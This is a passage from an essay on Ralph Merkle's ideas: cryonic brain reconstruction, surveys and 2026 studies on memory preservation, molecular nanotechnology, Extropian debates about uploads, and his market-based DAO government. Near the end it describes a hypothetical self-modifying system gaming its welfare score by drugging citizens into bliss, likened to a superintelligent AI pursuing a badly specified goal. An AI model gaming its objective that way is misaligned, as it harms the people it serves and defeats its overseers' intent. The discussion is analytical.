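A codebreaker whose reconstructed machine produces several pages of sensible English can be sure the wiring is right, because wrong wiring would almost never do that. Producing a working brain would not show that its wiring matches the patient's, since billions of people have working brains that are all wired differently. Merkle writes that his method would arrive at "a neuronal structure consistent with the original data". That structure must be close to the patient's own if the data are rich, but poor data would fit many different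 people.

The visual system is also a favourable example, because everyone's visual cortex responds to a line in much the same way, so the software can correct it towards a known answer. Nobody knows what a particular patient's memory of a childhood holiday should look like, so the method works less well on the circuits that make people individuals than on those they share. It could help indirectly by establishing the general layout, which would leave less uncertainty about the rest, but it could not recover a memory whose own traces had gone.

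*Reading the Unreadable*, a 2026 essay in favour of cryonics, defends Merkle with the example of the Herculaneum scrolls, which the eruption of Vesuvius turned to charcoal in AD 79. In 2023 and 2024 researchers used X-ray scans and machine learning to read long passages from a scroll that nobody could unroll. This is good evidence that information can survive drastic damage until better instruments can read it, but in this case the ink was still there. Where part of a scroll is missing, a scholar can supply the most likely Greek words without knowing whether the author wrote them.

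In February 2000 Hal Finney recommended the paper to the Extropian email list. Eugene Leitl, another member, called its account of the damaged tissue "entirely incorrect", but didn't say what was wrong with it. He also objected that Merkle treats freezing as a reversible process. That objection is only partly fair, because although Merkle does say that the laws of physics are reversible, he adds that heat from outside introduces random noise, which he compares to a key the codebreaker does not have.

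However, the length of the key matters. Codebreakers can defeat a short or patterned key, but nobody can break a cipher whose key is random, as long as the message, and used only once. Merkle's examples of supposedly unbreakable codes that failed, such as Enigma, did not use such keys. Whether a frozen brain resembles a breakable or an unbreakable cipher depends on how the amount of noise compares with the amount of redundancy, and Merkle estimates neither.

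The cryobiologist Gregory Fahy had already reviewed an earlier article by Merkle on brain repair. Fahy (1991), in *Molecular Repair of the Brain*, mostly attacked the idea of rebuilding tissue at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, where molecules have too little energy for ordinary chemistry. Merkle replied that highly reactive fragments would bond even in extreme cold if a machine held them in place. He added that most of the repair would consist of editing a digital description, much as a writer corrects a text before printing it. This answers many of Fahy's practical objections but not his last one, which also applies to the 1994 paper. Fahy argued that the more function a tissue has lost, the more structure it has probably lost, and the harder it is to infer the original structure. Merkle answered only that computer analysis should cope with "remarkably bad circumstances".

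### The argument for signing up

Merkle thought dying patients should not wait for a proper trial of cryonics, which would take a century or more. In the meantime, he recommended weighing the possible harm against the possible benefit. He argued that a legally dead patient has little to lose and might recover completely, so freezing is the cautious choice and fits the doctor's rule to "do no harm".

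The payoff table that Merkle helped to popularise makes the same case. *Will Cryonics Work?*, another page on his website, presents it as a trial in which the frozen patients may live and the control group is certain to die. Merkle did not originate the underlying idea. In August 1999 a member of the Extropians' list credited it to Drexler and asked where he had first presented it. More replied that it was not Drexler's either, that it had been around for at least 12 years, and that Merkle had given "a particularly nice version" of it a few years earlier.

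Merkle points out in the 1994 paper that the table settles the question only if cryonics is free. Otherwise, signing up makes sense when *p* × *V* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of revival, *V* is the value a person places on it and *c* is the cost. Someone who values revival at 100 times the cost needs a chance of more than 1 per cent.

Merkle had described the decision in similar terms in the September 1993 issue of *Cryonics*. In his model, people sign up when their estimate of the chance of success exceeds a personal threshold. Someone with a threshold of 1 per cent and an initial estimate of 0.1 per cent does nothing, but may sign up after learning about nanotechnology and raising the estimate to 10 per cent. People who oppose cryonics on other grounds have a threshold of 100 per cent and would refuse even if it were proven to work.

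*Will Cryonics Work?* puts the chance at 85 per cent or higher, far above any ordinary threshold, and treats dementia before death as the main remaining risk. This figure assumes that the patient is well preserved, that nanotechnology develops more or less as expected and that civilisation does not collapse. Most sceptics doubt at least one of these, so the estimate is unlikely to change their minds. Merkle also relies on the lack of evidence that current procedures destroy the information, but this counts for little because nobody has a test that could detect its loss.

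### Memory in preserved brains

Merkle assumed that long-term memory lies in lasting physical changes, mainly at the synapses. Long-term memories survive when surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, which is good evidence that they are stored in lasting physical changes. The evidence that these changes are mainly at the synapses is less complete. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, found that the vast majority of studies supported the role of synapses, but that conclusive proof was still missing.

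Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, some of whom specialised in how the brain stores memories. About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. They disagreed about how detailed a record one would need to read a memory, but a majority thought that at least some cases would require the types and positions of individual biomolecules. This gives some support to another of Leitl's complaints, that Merkle chose the level of detail arbitrarily when he should have assumed the worst.

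The survey also asked about a brain preserved under ideal conditions by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue with chemicals before cooling it. The median estimate was a 41 per cent chance that such a brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, but answers clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent. Specialists in memory gave a median of 30 per cent and the other neuroscientists 50 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 12 per cent of the specialists and 7 per cent of the others replied, so the figures may not represent the field.

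Respondents also estimated the chance of building an emulation that reproduced an animal's long-term memory behaviour from its preserved brain. The median was 40 per cent if the builders had recordings of brain activity only from other members of the species, and 62 per cent if they also had recordings from the same animal, made while it was alive. Merkle proposed to correct the wiring with general knowledge of how brains work, but the neuroscientists evidently thought that knowledge of the individual would help a good deal.

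Doctors appear to be more sceptical. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) surveyed 334 American physicians in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, and epocrates reported the result under the title *1 in 4 doctors say brain preservation after death could work* (2026). But few physicians study how memory is stored, so the survey is better evidence of medical opinion than of feasibility.

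Laboratory work has made the most progress on preserving brain structure. In 2026 Aurelia Song and colleagues preserved whole pig brains with chemical fixation and cooling. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, the procedure would be compatible with physician-assisted death. The fine structure looked remarkably intact, but Future Timeline (2026) notes that the researchers recovered no brain activity or memory.

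Fahy, who criticised Merkle in 1991, has since produced some of the most relevant evidence in Merkle's favour. He and his colleagues preserved whole brains by vitrification, in which high concentrations of antifreeze chemicals turn the tissue into a glass without forming ice. Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification* reproduces the abstract of their 2026 paper, which reports that the method preserves fine structure without chemical fixation. The team vitrified one of the brains, from a 73-year-old man, about seven hours after his legal death. According to *Reading the Unreadable*, samples showed shrunken but largely intact cells and synapses, with no visible ice damage. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a commentary on the paper, notes that the team examined the rehydrated human tissue only with a light microscope, which cannot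 show whether its connections could be traced.

Vitrified tissue can also work again. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) stored slices of mouse hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, below −130 °C for up to a week. After rewarming, the neurons passed signals again, and their synapses could still undergo long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening that most neuroscientists connect with learning. The experiment tested whether the tissue could form new traces, not whether old ones had survived. The slices were also only about a third of a millimetre thick and cooled at an estimated 130 °C a second, far faster than anyone could cool a whole human brain.

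None of these results applies directly to the patients Merkle had in mind in 1994, whose brains were frozen, not vitrified. German and colleagues note that freezing causes an obvious loss of synaptic connections. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* describes large ice cavities that grossly distort the tissue in rabbit brains slowly frozen with glycerol, the antifreeze of that period. *Decompacting Identity*, a 2026 account of such injuries, warns that they probably still occur in patients whom the chemicals reach poorly.

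Reconstructing these brains depends entirely on inference. Two cryonics researchers, Chana Phaedra and Aschwin de Wolf, have taken up the problem, which they call "reconstructive connectomics". It involves studying each kind of damage and writing software to work out what was there before. Researchers could test Merkle's proposal without freezing a brain. They could take a finished wiring map, such as that of the fruit fly, delete or blur some of its connections, and see whether the software restored the original wiring or different wiring that also worked.

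## Merkle, Drexler, Moravec and More on nanotechnology and intelligent machines

Merkle's schemes for uploading and for repairing frozen brains both rely on molecular nanotechnology. His second and last article for *Extropy*, the "Nanotechnology Conference Report" in issue 17, was also about molecular nanotechnology. More (1996), in *EXTROPY #17 details*, advertised the article to the email list in one line: "Progress in the smallest science, Ralph Merkle investigates."

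More did not name the conference, but it was probably the Fourth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology, held in Palo Alto in November 1995. Merkle chaired it, so readers may well have got an organiser's view of the field's progress. More's one line suggests that Merkle reported on recent research, but does not indicate that he discussed machine intelligence. The same issue had an article by the roboticist Ari Requicha on programming matter like software.

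### The collaboration with Drexler

Merkle and Drexler worked together mainly through the Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped found in 1986. They spoke one after the other at a Foresight members' weekend in October 1996. Drexler reviewed the ten years since *Engines of Creation*, and Merkle surveyed the designs that researchers were developing on computers because nobody could yet build them. *Talks and Posters*, Foresight's programme for the next conference Merkle chaired, lists a simulation of one such design, the "Drexler-Merkle gears", by Tahir Cagin and colleagues.

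Merkle also worked out "convergent assembly", in which machines join tiny blocks into larger and larger parts until the product is big enough to hold. According to the Foresight Institute, Drexler and Chris Phoenix adopted it in 2004 for their design of a desktop factory.

Merkle and Drexler's joint paper, *Helical logic* (1996), proposed a computer in which the presence of a single electron stands for 1 and its absence for 0. A rotating electric field carries the electrons along tiny spiral tracks, much as an Archimedes' screw lifts water. At a switch, a track splits into two branches beside a neighboring track. An electron on the neighboring track repels the arriving electron into one branch, and if the neighboring track is empty, the arriving electron takes the other. The circuit can also do this in reverse to merge the branches, so it rarely has to erase information.

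This matters because erasing information produces heat. Erasing one bit releases at least 0.7 *kT*, where *kT* is the typical energy of random thermal motion, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. This is tiny, but a molecular computer would perform so many operations in so small a space that it could melt.

### What a molecular computer could run

In *Science, Technology, and Exaltation*, a keynote speech to the Mormon Transhumanist Association, Merkle (2015) described a one-litre computer that might cost a few dollars. Its 10¹⁸ logic elements would each work a billion times a second, giving 10²⁷ operations a second. If every operation erased a bit, the computer would give off 3 million watts, as much as 3,000 hair dryers. Merkle said that reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, would reduce this to a couple of watts.

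Whether it would depends on the design. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, gives energy figures for helical logic and for Drexler's earlier "rod logic", in which molecular rods slide and block one another. Multiplying them by 10²⁷ gives the power of the one-litre computer:

| Kind of logic | Energy per operation | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, at the theoretical minimum | 0.7 *kT* | 3 million watts |
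| Rod logic | 0.003 *kT* | 12,000 watts |
| Helical logic | 10⁻⁷ *kT* | Under 1 watt, before refrigeration |

Rod logic would still produce far too much heat for a box that size. Helical logic would not, but Merkle and Drexler envisioned it running at about one degree above absolute zero. A refrigerator needs at least 300 joules of work to move one joule of heat from that temperature to room temperature, so total power consumption could exceed 100 watts. Nobody has built a molecular computer of either kind.

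Merkle told his audience that the litre would match 10¹¹ human brains, or about ten times the population of the world. This agrees with his 1993 article, in which he allowed 10¹⁶ operations a second for each brain. But memory would run out much sooner. At one bit per atom, the density Merkle had predicted in 1993, a litre would hold about 10²⁶ bits. An upload needs 10¹⁸ bits, so the litre would have room for 100 million people. To use all the processing power, the computer would have to run each of them 1,000 times faster than a biological brain.

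Uploading is one way cheap hardware could lead to superintelligent machines. A fast enough upload would do a thousand years of thinking in a year, and could spend some of that time improving its own design. Cheap hardware helps less with designing a mind from scratch, because the designer also has to know what program to run.

Moravec argued over this point with the computer scientist John Holland at a symposium at Stanford University on 1 April 2000. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had organised it to ask whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Mike Linksvayer (2000) reported in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, an account for the Extropians' list, that Holland compared machine intelligence to fusion power, which had made little progress in five decades because it lacked good theory. Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil thought that the computers of the day were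 simply too small and slow. Machine intelligence has since advanced a long way on ordinary silicon chips, without needing molecular ones.

### The 1993 poll and the state of the technology in 2026

In his 1994 conference paper, Merkle reported a show of hands at the Third Foresight Conference, which about 150 researchers attended in Palo Alto in 1993. Almost all of them expected molecular nanotechnology to arrive eventually, and over half expected it within 20 to 40 years (2013 to 2033).

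The vote was a poor sample of scientific opinion because chemists who thought the idea hopeless had little reason to attend, and voters could see how their neighbours were voting.

The forecast still has seven years to run, but it looks unlikely to come true. Researchers can move single atoms around on a surface with a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument invented in 1981 that has an extremely sharp tip, and have spelled out company logos that way. Nobody has built a general-purpose machine that can assemble products from atoms. In September 2025 Merkle's home page still described such manufacturing systems as "today theoretical".

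Merkle's predictions have moved later over time. In 1993 he expected one-bit-per-atom storage by 2020 at the latest. In 2015 he said that trends suggested molecular nanotechnology was another 15 to 20 years away, but that the date depended on whether anyone paid for it. He guessed that the whole project would cost a billion dollars. The first $20 million would pay computational chemists to model every reaction and every important part, much as Boeing designs an aircraft on a computer before building it.

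He blamed politics for the lack of money. He said the American government's nanotechnology programme had set aside funds to study whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but the money disappeared after Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in 2000. Joy's article warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might destroy humanity, and officials feared a backlash.

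There were also scientific reasons to hesitate. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate who had given the keynote at Merkle's 1997 conference, argued in 2001 that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to put atoms where the designer wanted them. Drexler, Merkle and several colleagues replied that ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, work without such fingers. That is a fair answer to the claim that molecular assembly is impossible, but ribosomes make only proteins, in water, and Merkle wanted machines that could make almost anything.

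### Machines as successors, rivals or parts of ourselves

Other writers for the Extropians wrote more than Merkle about what intelligent machines would do to people. Two of them, Moravec and More, had articles in *Extropy* 10, the issue before the one with Merkle's article on uploading. The contents list in Extropy Institute's *Extropy n.2* (1993) includes Moravec's "Pigs in Cyberspace" and More's "Technological Self-Transformation".

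Moravec thought that robots would settle space because biological humans are badly suited to it. As the robots ran out of new territory, they would compete by making better use of the matter they already had, until every part of it was doing useful computation. A person could join them by uploading, but would do badly because human minds expect a body and a physical world. The upload would have to use computing power to simulate both, while the artificial minds dealt with the data directly. To keep up, it would have to replace one human habit of thought after another. Moravec concluded that the result might be wonderful, but would hardly be human.

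Moravec described the earlier stages in "The Age of Robots", his paper in the proceedings of Extro 1. Robots would first match the abilities of reptiles, then learn like mammals, then model the world as primates do, and within about half a century reason like people. He was content for readers to see these machines as either humanity's successors or humanity in a new form.

Moravec's argument complicates Merkle's case for uploading, which concerns the upload when it first wakes up. Moravec was asking what would become of it after years of competition. Both could be right. Uploading could save a person's life, and economic pressure could then gradually change that person into something else.

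Hanson described the economic pressure more precisely in "If Uploads Come First". Training a skilled worker takes decades, but copying an upload takes as long as copying a file. Employers could keep copying the best workers, and the copies would compete for the same jobs until wages barely covered the cost of running a copy. People who refused to copy themselves would soon be a tiny minority of the workforce, though anyone who owned land or shares might become rich. If a few dollars of hardware could hold 100 million workers, as with Merkle's one-litre computer, no biological person could live on the wages an upload would accept.

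More, by contrast, expected people to build intelligent technology into themselves instead of competing with it, and he made self-transformation one of the values in the Extropian Principles. On this view, Moravec's upload grows as it gives up its human habits one by one, and it loses nothing it should want to keep. This works best for someone who chooses each change freely. It is less comforting to someone who must accept the changes to earn a living, as Hanson's argument suggests many uploads would.

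Drexler was the most worried of the four. In *Engines of Creation* he warned that self-copying assemblers and thinking machines both threatened human life. Assemblers could outcompete plants and bacteria and spread until they had turned the living world to dust, a disaster he called "grey goo". Governments have always needed people as workers and soldiers, but a state with obedient thinking machines could do without them. Drexler did not think banning the technology would work. A few years later, in a chapter reproduced by the Foresight Institute, he and his co-authors argued that any fairly cheap technology with enormous commercial, medical and military uses would almost certainly appear, so people had to prepare for it.

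### Merkle on self-replicating machines

Merkle addressed the first of Drexler's dangers, self-replicating machines, and mostly left aside the second, intelligent machines. The two need different remedies. A self-replicating machine no smarter than a bacterium can do great harm because there are so many copies of it, while a single intelligent machine could be dangerous because it could plan and get around the obstacles people put in its way.

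According to Foresight Institute, the programme of the first Foresight conference in 1989 included Merkle's talk "Risk Assessment" before a panel on mistakes to avoid in regulating nanotechnology. MIT Press published a chapter titled "Risk Assessment" in the conference book in 1992. *The Risks of Nanotechnology*, a lecture slide that draws on page 287 of the book, lists self-replicating systems and accidents as the topics but does not identify which contributor wrote that page.

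Merkle's views are much clearer from Hofstadter's symposium. Engelbart (2000), in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, forwarded an announcement that called Merkle "Foresight's own Ralph Merkle", and he spoke for nanotechnology at the event. Joy put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 per cent, as Linksvayer remembered it, and called on scientists to "relinquish" dangerous knowledge. Merkle and Moravec opposed him, with support from Kurzweil.

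Merkle's main safeguard was the "broadcast architecture". A living cell carries its own instructions in its DNA, so it can multiply wherever it finds food. Merkle's replicators would not carry a complete set of instructions and would depend on a central computer to send each step. If the computer stopped sending instructions, they would stop copying themselves.

Linksvayer agreed with Merkle about relinquishment but was not convinced by this safeguard. He argued that molecular memory would be so cheap that leaving the instructions out would save little, and that anyone who broke into the transmissions could send harmful ones. He thought it would be simpler to build machines that performed one task a fixed number of times and then shut down. His point about break-ins is good, although Merkle, an experienced cryptographer, would presumably have the machines check where their instructions came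 from. The safeguard also would not stop someone from deliberately building a replicator that contains its own instructions.

Drexler and Phoenix later removed much of the risk of accidents in another way. In their factory, fixed machines work along a production line, and one that came loose would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. Merkle's convergent assembly helped make this design possible. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle likewise advised against medical devices that copy themselves inside the body, since a factory can make simpler and safer ones. They expected governments everywhere to regulate artificial replicators very tightly.

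Merkle discussed deliberate abuse of nanotechnology in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2001. In the passage that appears in Foresight Institute's *Merkle in Spectrum*, he argued that vigorous research was the best protection because it would reveal the threats and how to counter them. Networks of sensors could detect a build-up of weapons, and replicating factories could mass-produce defences. But the same factories could produce weapons just as quickly, so the plan works only if the defenders stay ahead. Joy had raised this difficulty at Stanford when he asked whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive. According to The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, a report by an audience member who sympathised with Joy, Merkle avoided the question.

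By 2015 Merkle was recommending secrecy. He told the Mormon Transhumanist Association that the best way to reduce the risk was a project known to few people and funded by responsible backers, who would sell the products but keep the methods secret. He also mentioned the safety guidelines that he and others had drawn up for Foresight. A secret project would make it harder for terrorists to copy the technology, but outsiders would be unable to judge whether the backers were responsible.

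### Merkle on intelligent machines

Merkle gave no warning about intelligent machines in his 1993 article or his 1994 paper for the Extropians, and none is known from the 1996 report. He could have raised the subject in 1997, when he chaired the conference for which Gubrud (1997) wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that treated assemblers and "artificial general intelligence" together as threats to the military balance. At Stanford, Merkle took part in the argument about relinquishment, but Linksvayer does not mention him in the one about machine intelligence. The Integrity Papers say of him, "His concern isn't sentience." In 2015 he mentioned dangerous AI only while making fun of Joy's article.

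Merkle came much closer to the subject when he proposed a new kind of government. *DAOs, Democracy and Governance* (Merkle, 2016) gives the coming development of AI as one reason good government is becoming more important, and cites *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines smarter than people. Merkle published the article in *Cryonics*, ten years after Extropy Institute closed, and thanked Bostrom and Hanson for their comments.

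A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is an organisation whose rules run as a program on many computers at once, as Bitcoin's do, so that nobody can easily shut it down. In Merkle's version, citizens do not vote for candidates. Once a year each of them rates the past year from 0, the worst possible, to 1, the best possible. The average is that year's welfare score, and the government's goal combines it with the scores of later years:

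long-term welfare = 0.05 × this year's score + 0.95 × long-term welfare from next year

Traders then bet on long-term welfare with and without a proposed law. If the forecast with the law stays higher for a week, the law takes effect. Merkle took the idea of governing by such markets from Hanson, who had proposed in *Extropy* in the early 1990s that people bet on scientific questions.

The system can also rewrite its own rules, and Merkle described several ways it might go wrong. In his "nightmare scenario", the government finds that the easiest way to get perfect ratings is to stimulate the pleasure centres of its citizens' brains, so that they lie in permanent bliss and vote 1 every year. Merkle considered making some rules unchangeable to prevent this, but pointed out that any mistake in those rules would then be permanent.

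He also worried that rival organisations that improve themselves, but have no duty to look after people, might outcompete a government that has this duty. Merkle thought that a DAO serving all of humanity would probably win because people would prefer to support it. Even a successful DAO could be dangerous to outsiders, because its welfare score counts only citizens and it would have no reason to spare anyone else if a war looked profitable. Merkle saw this as an argument for making every human being a citizen.

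Betting markets would ignore a 20 per cent chance that a policy would kill everyone, because nobody will buy a bond that pays out only if the world has ended. Merkle suggested that a committee of experts should vote on such dangers shortly before the point of no return, and that traders should bet in advance on how the committee would vote. A slow disaster would also hardly affect today's decisions, because the welfare formula gives less than 8 per cent of the total weight to everything that happens more than 50 years ahead. Merkle acknowledged this weakness only in general terms.

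Bostrom feared that a superintelligent machine would pursue a badly specified goal exactly as its designers wrote it. The government that drugs its citizens to raise its score has the same fault, although Merkle was writing about an organisation in which human traders do most of the thinking.
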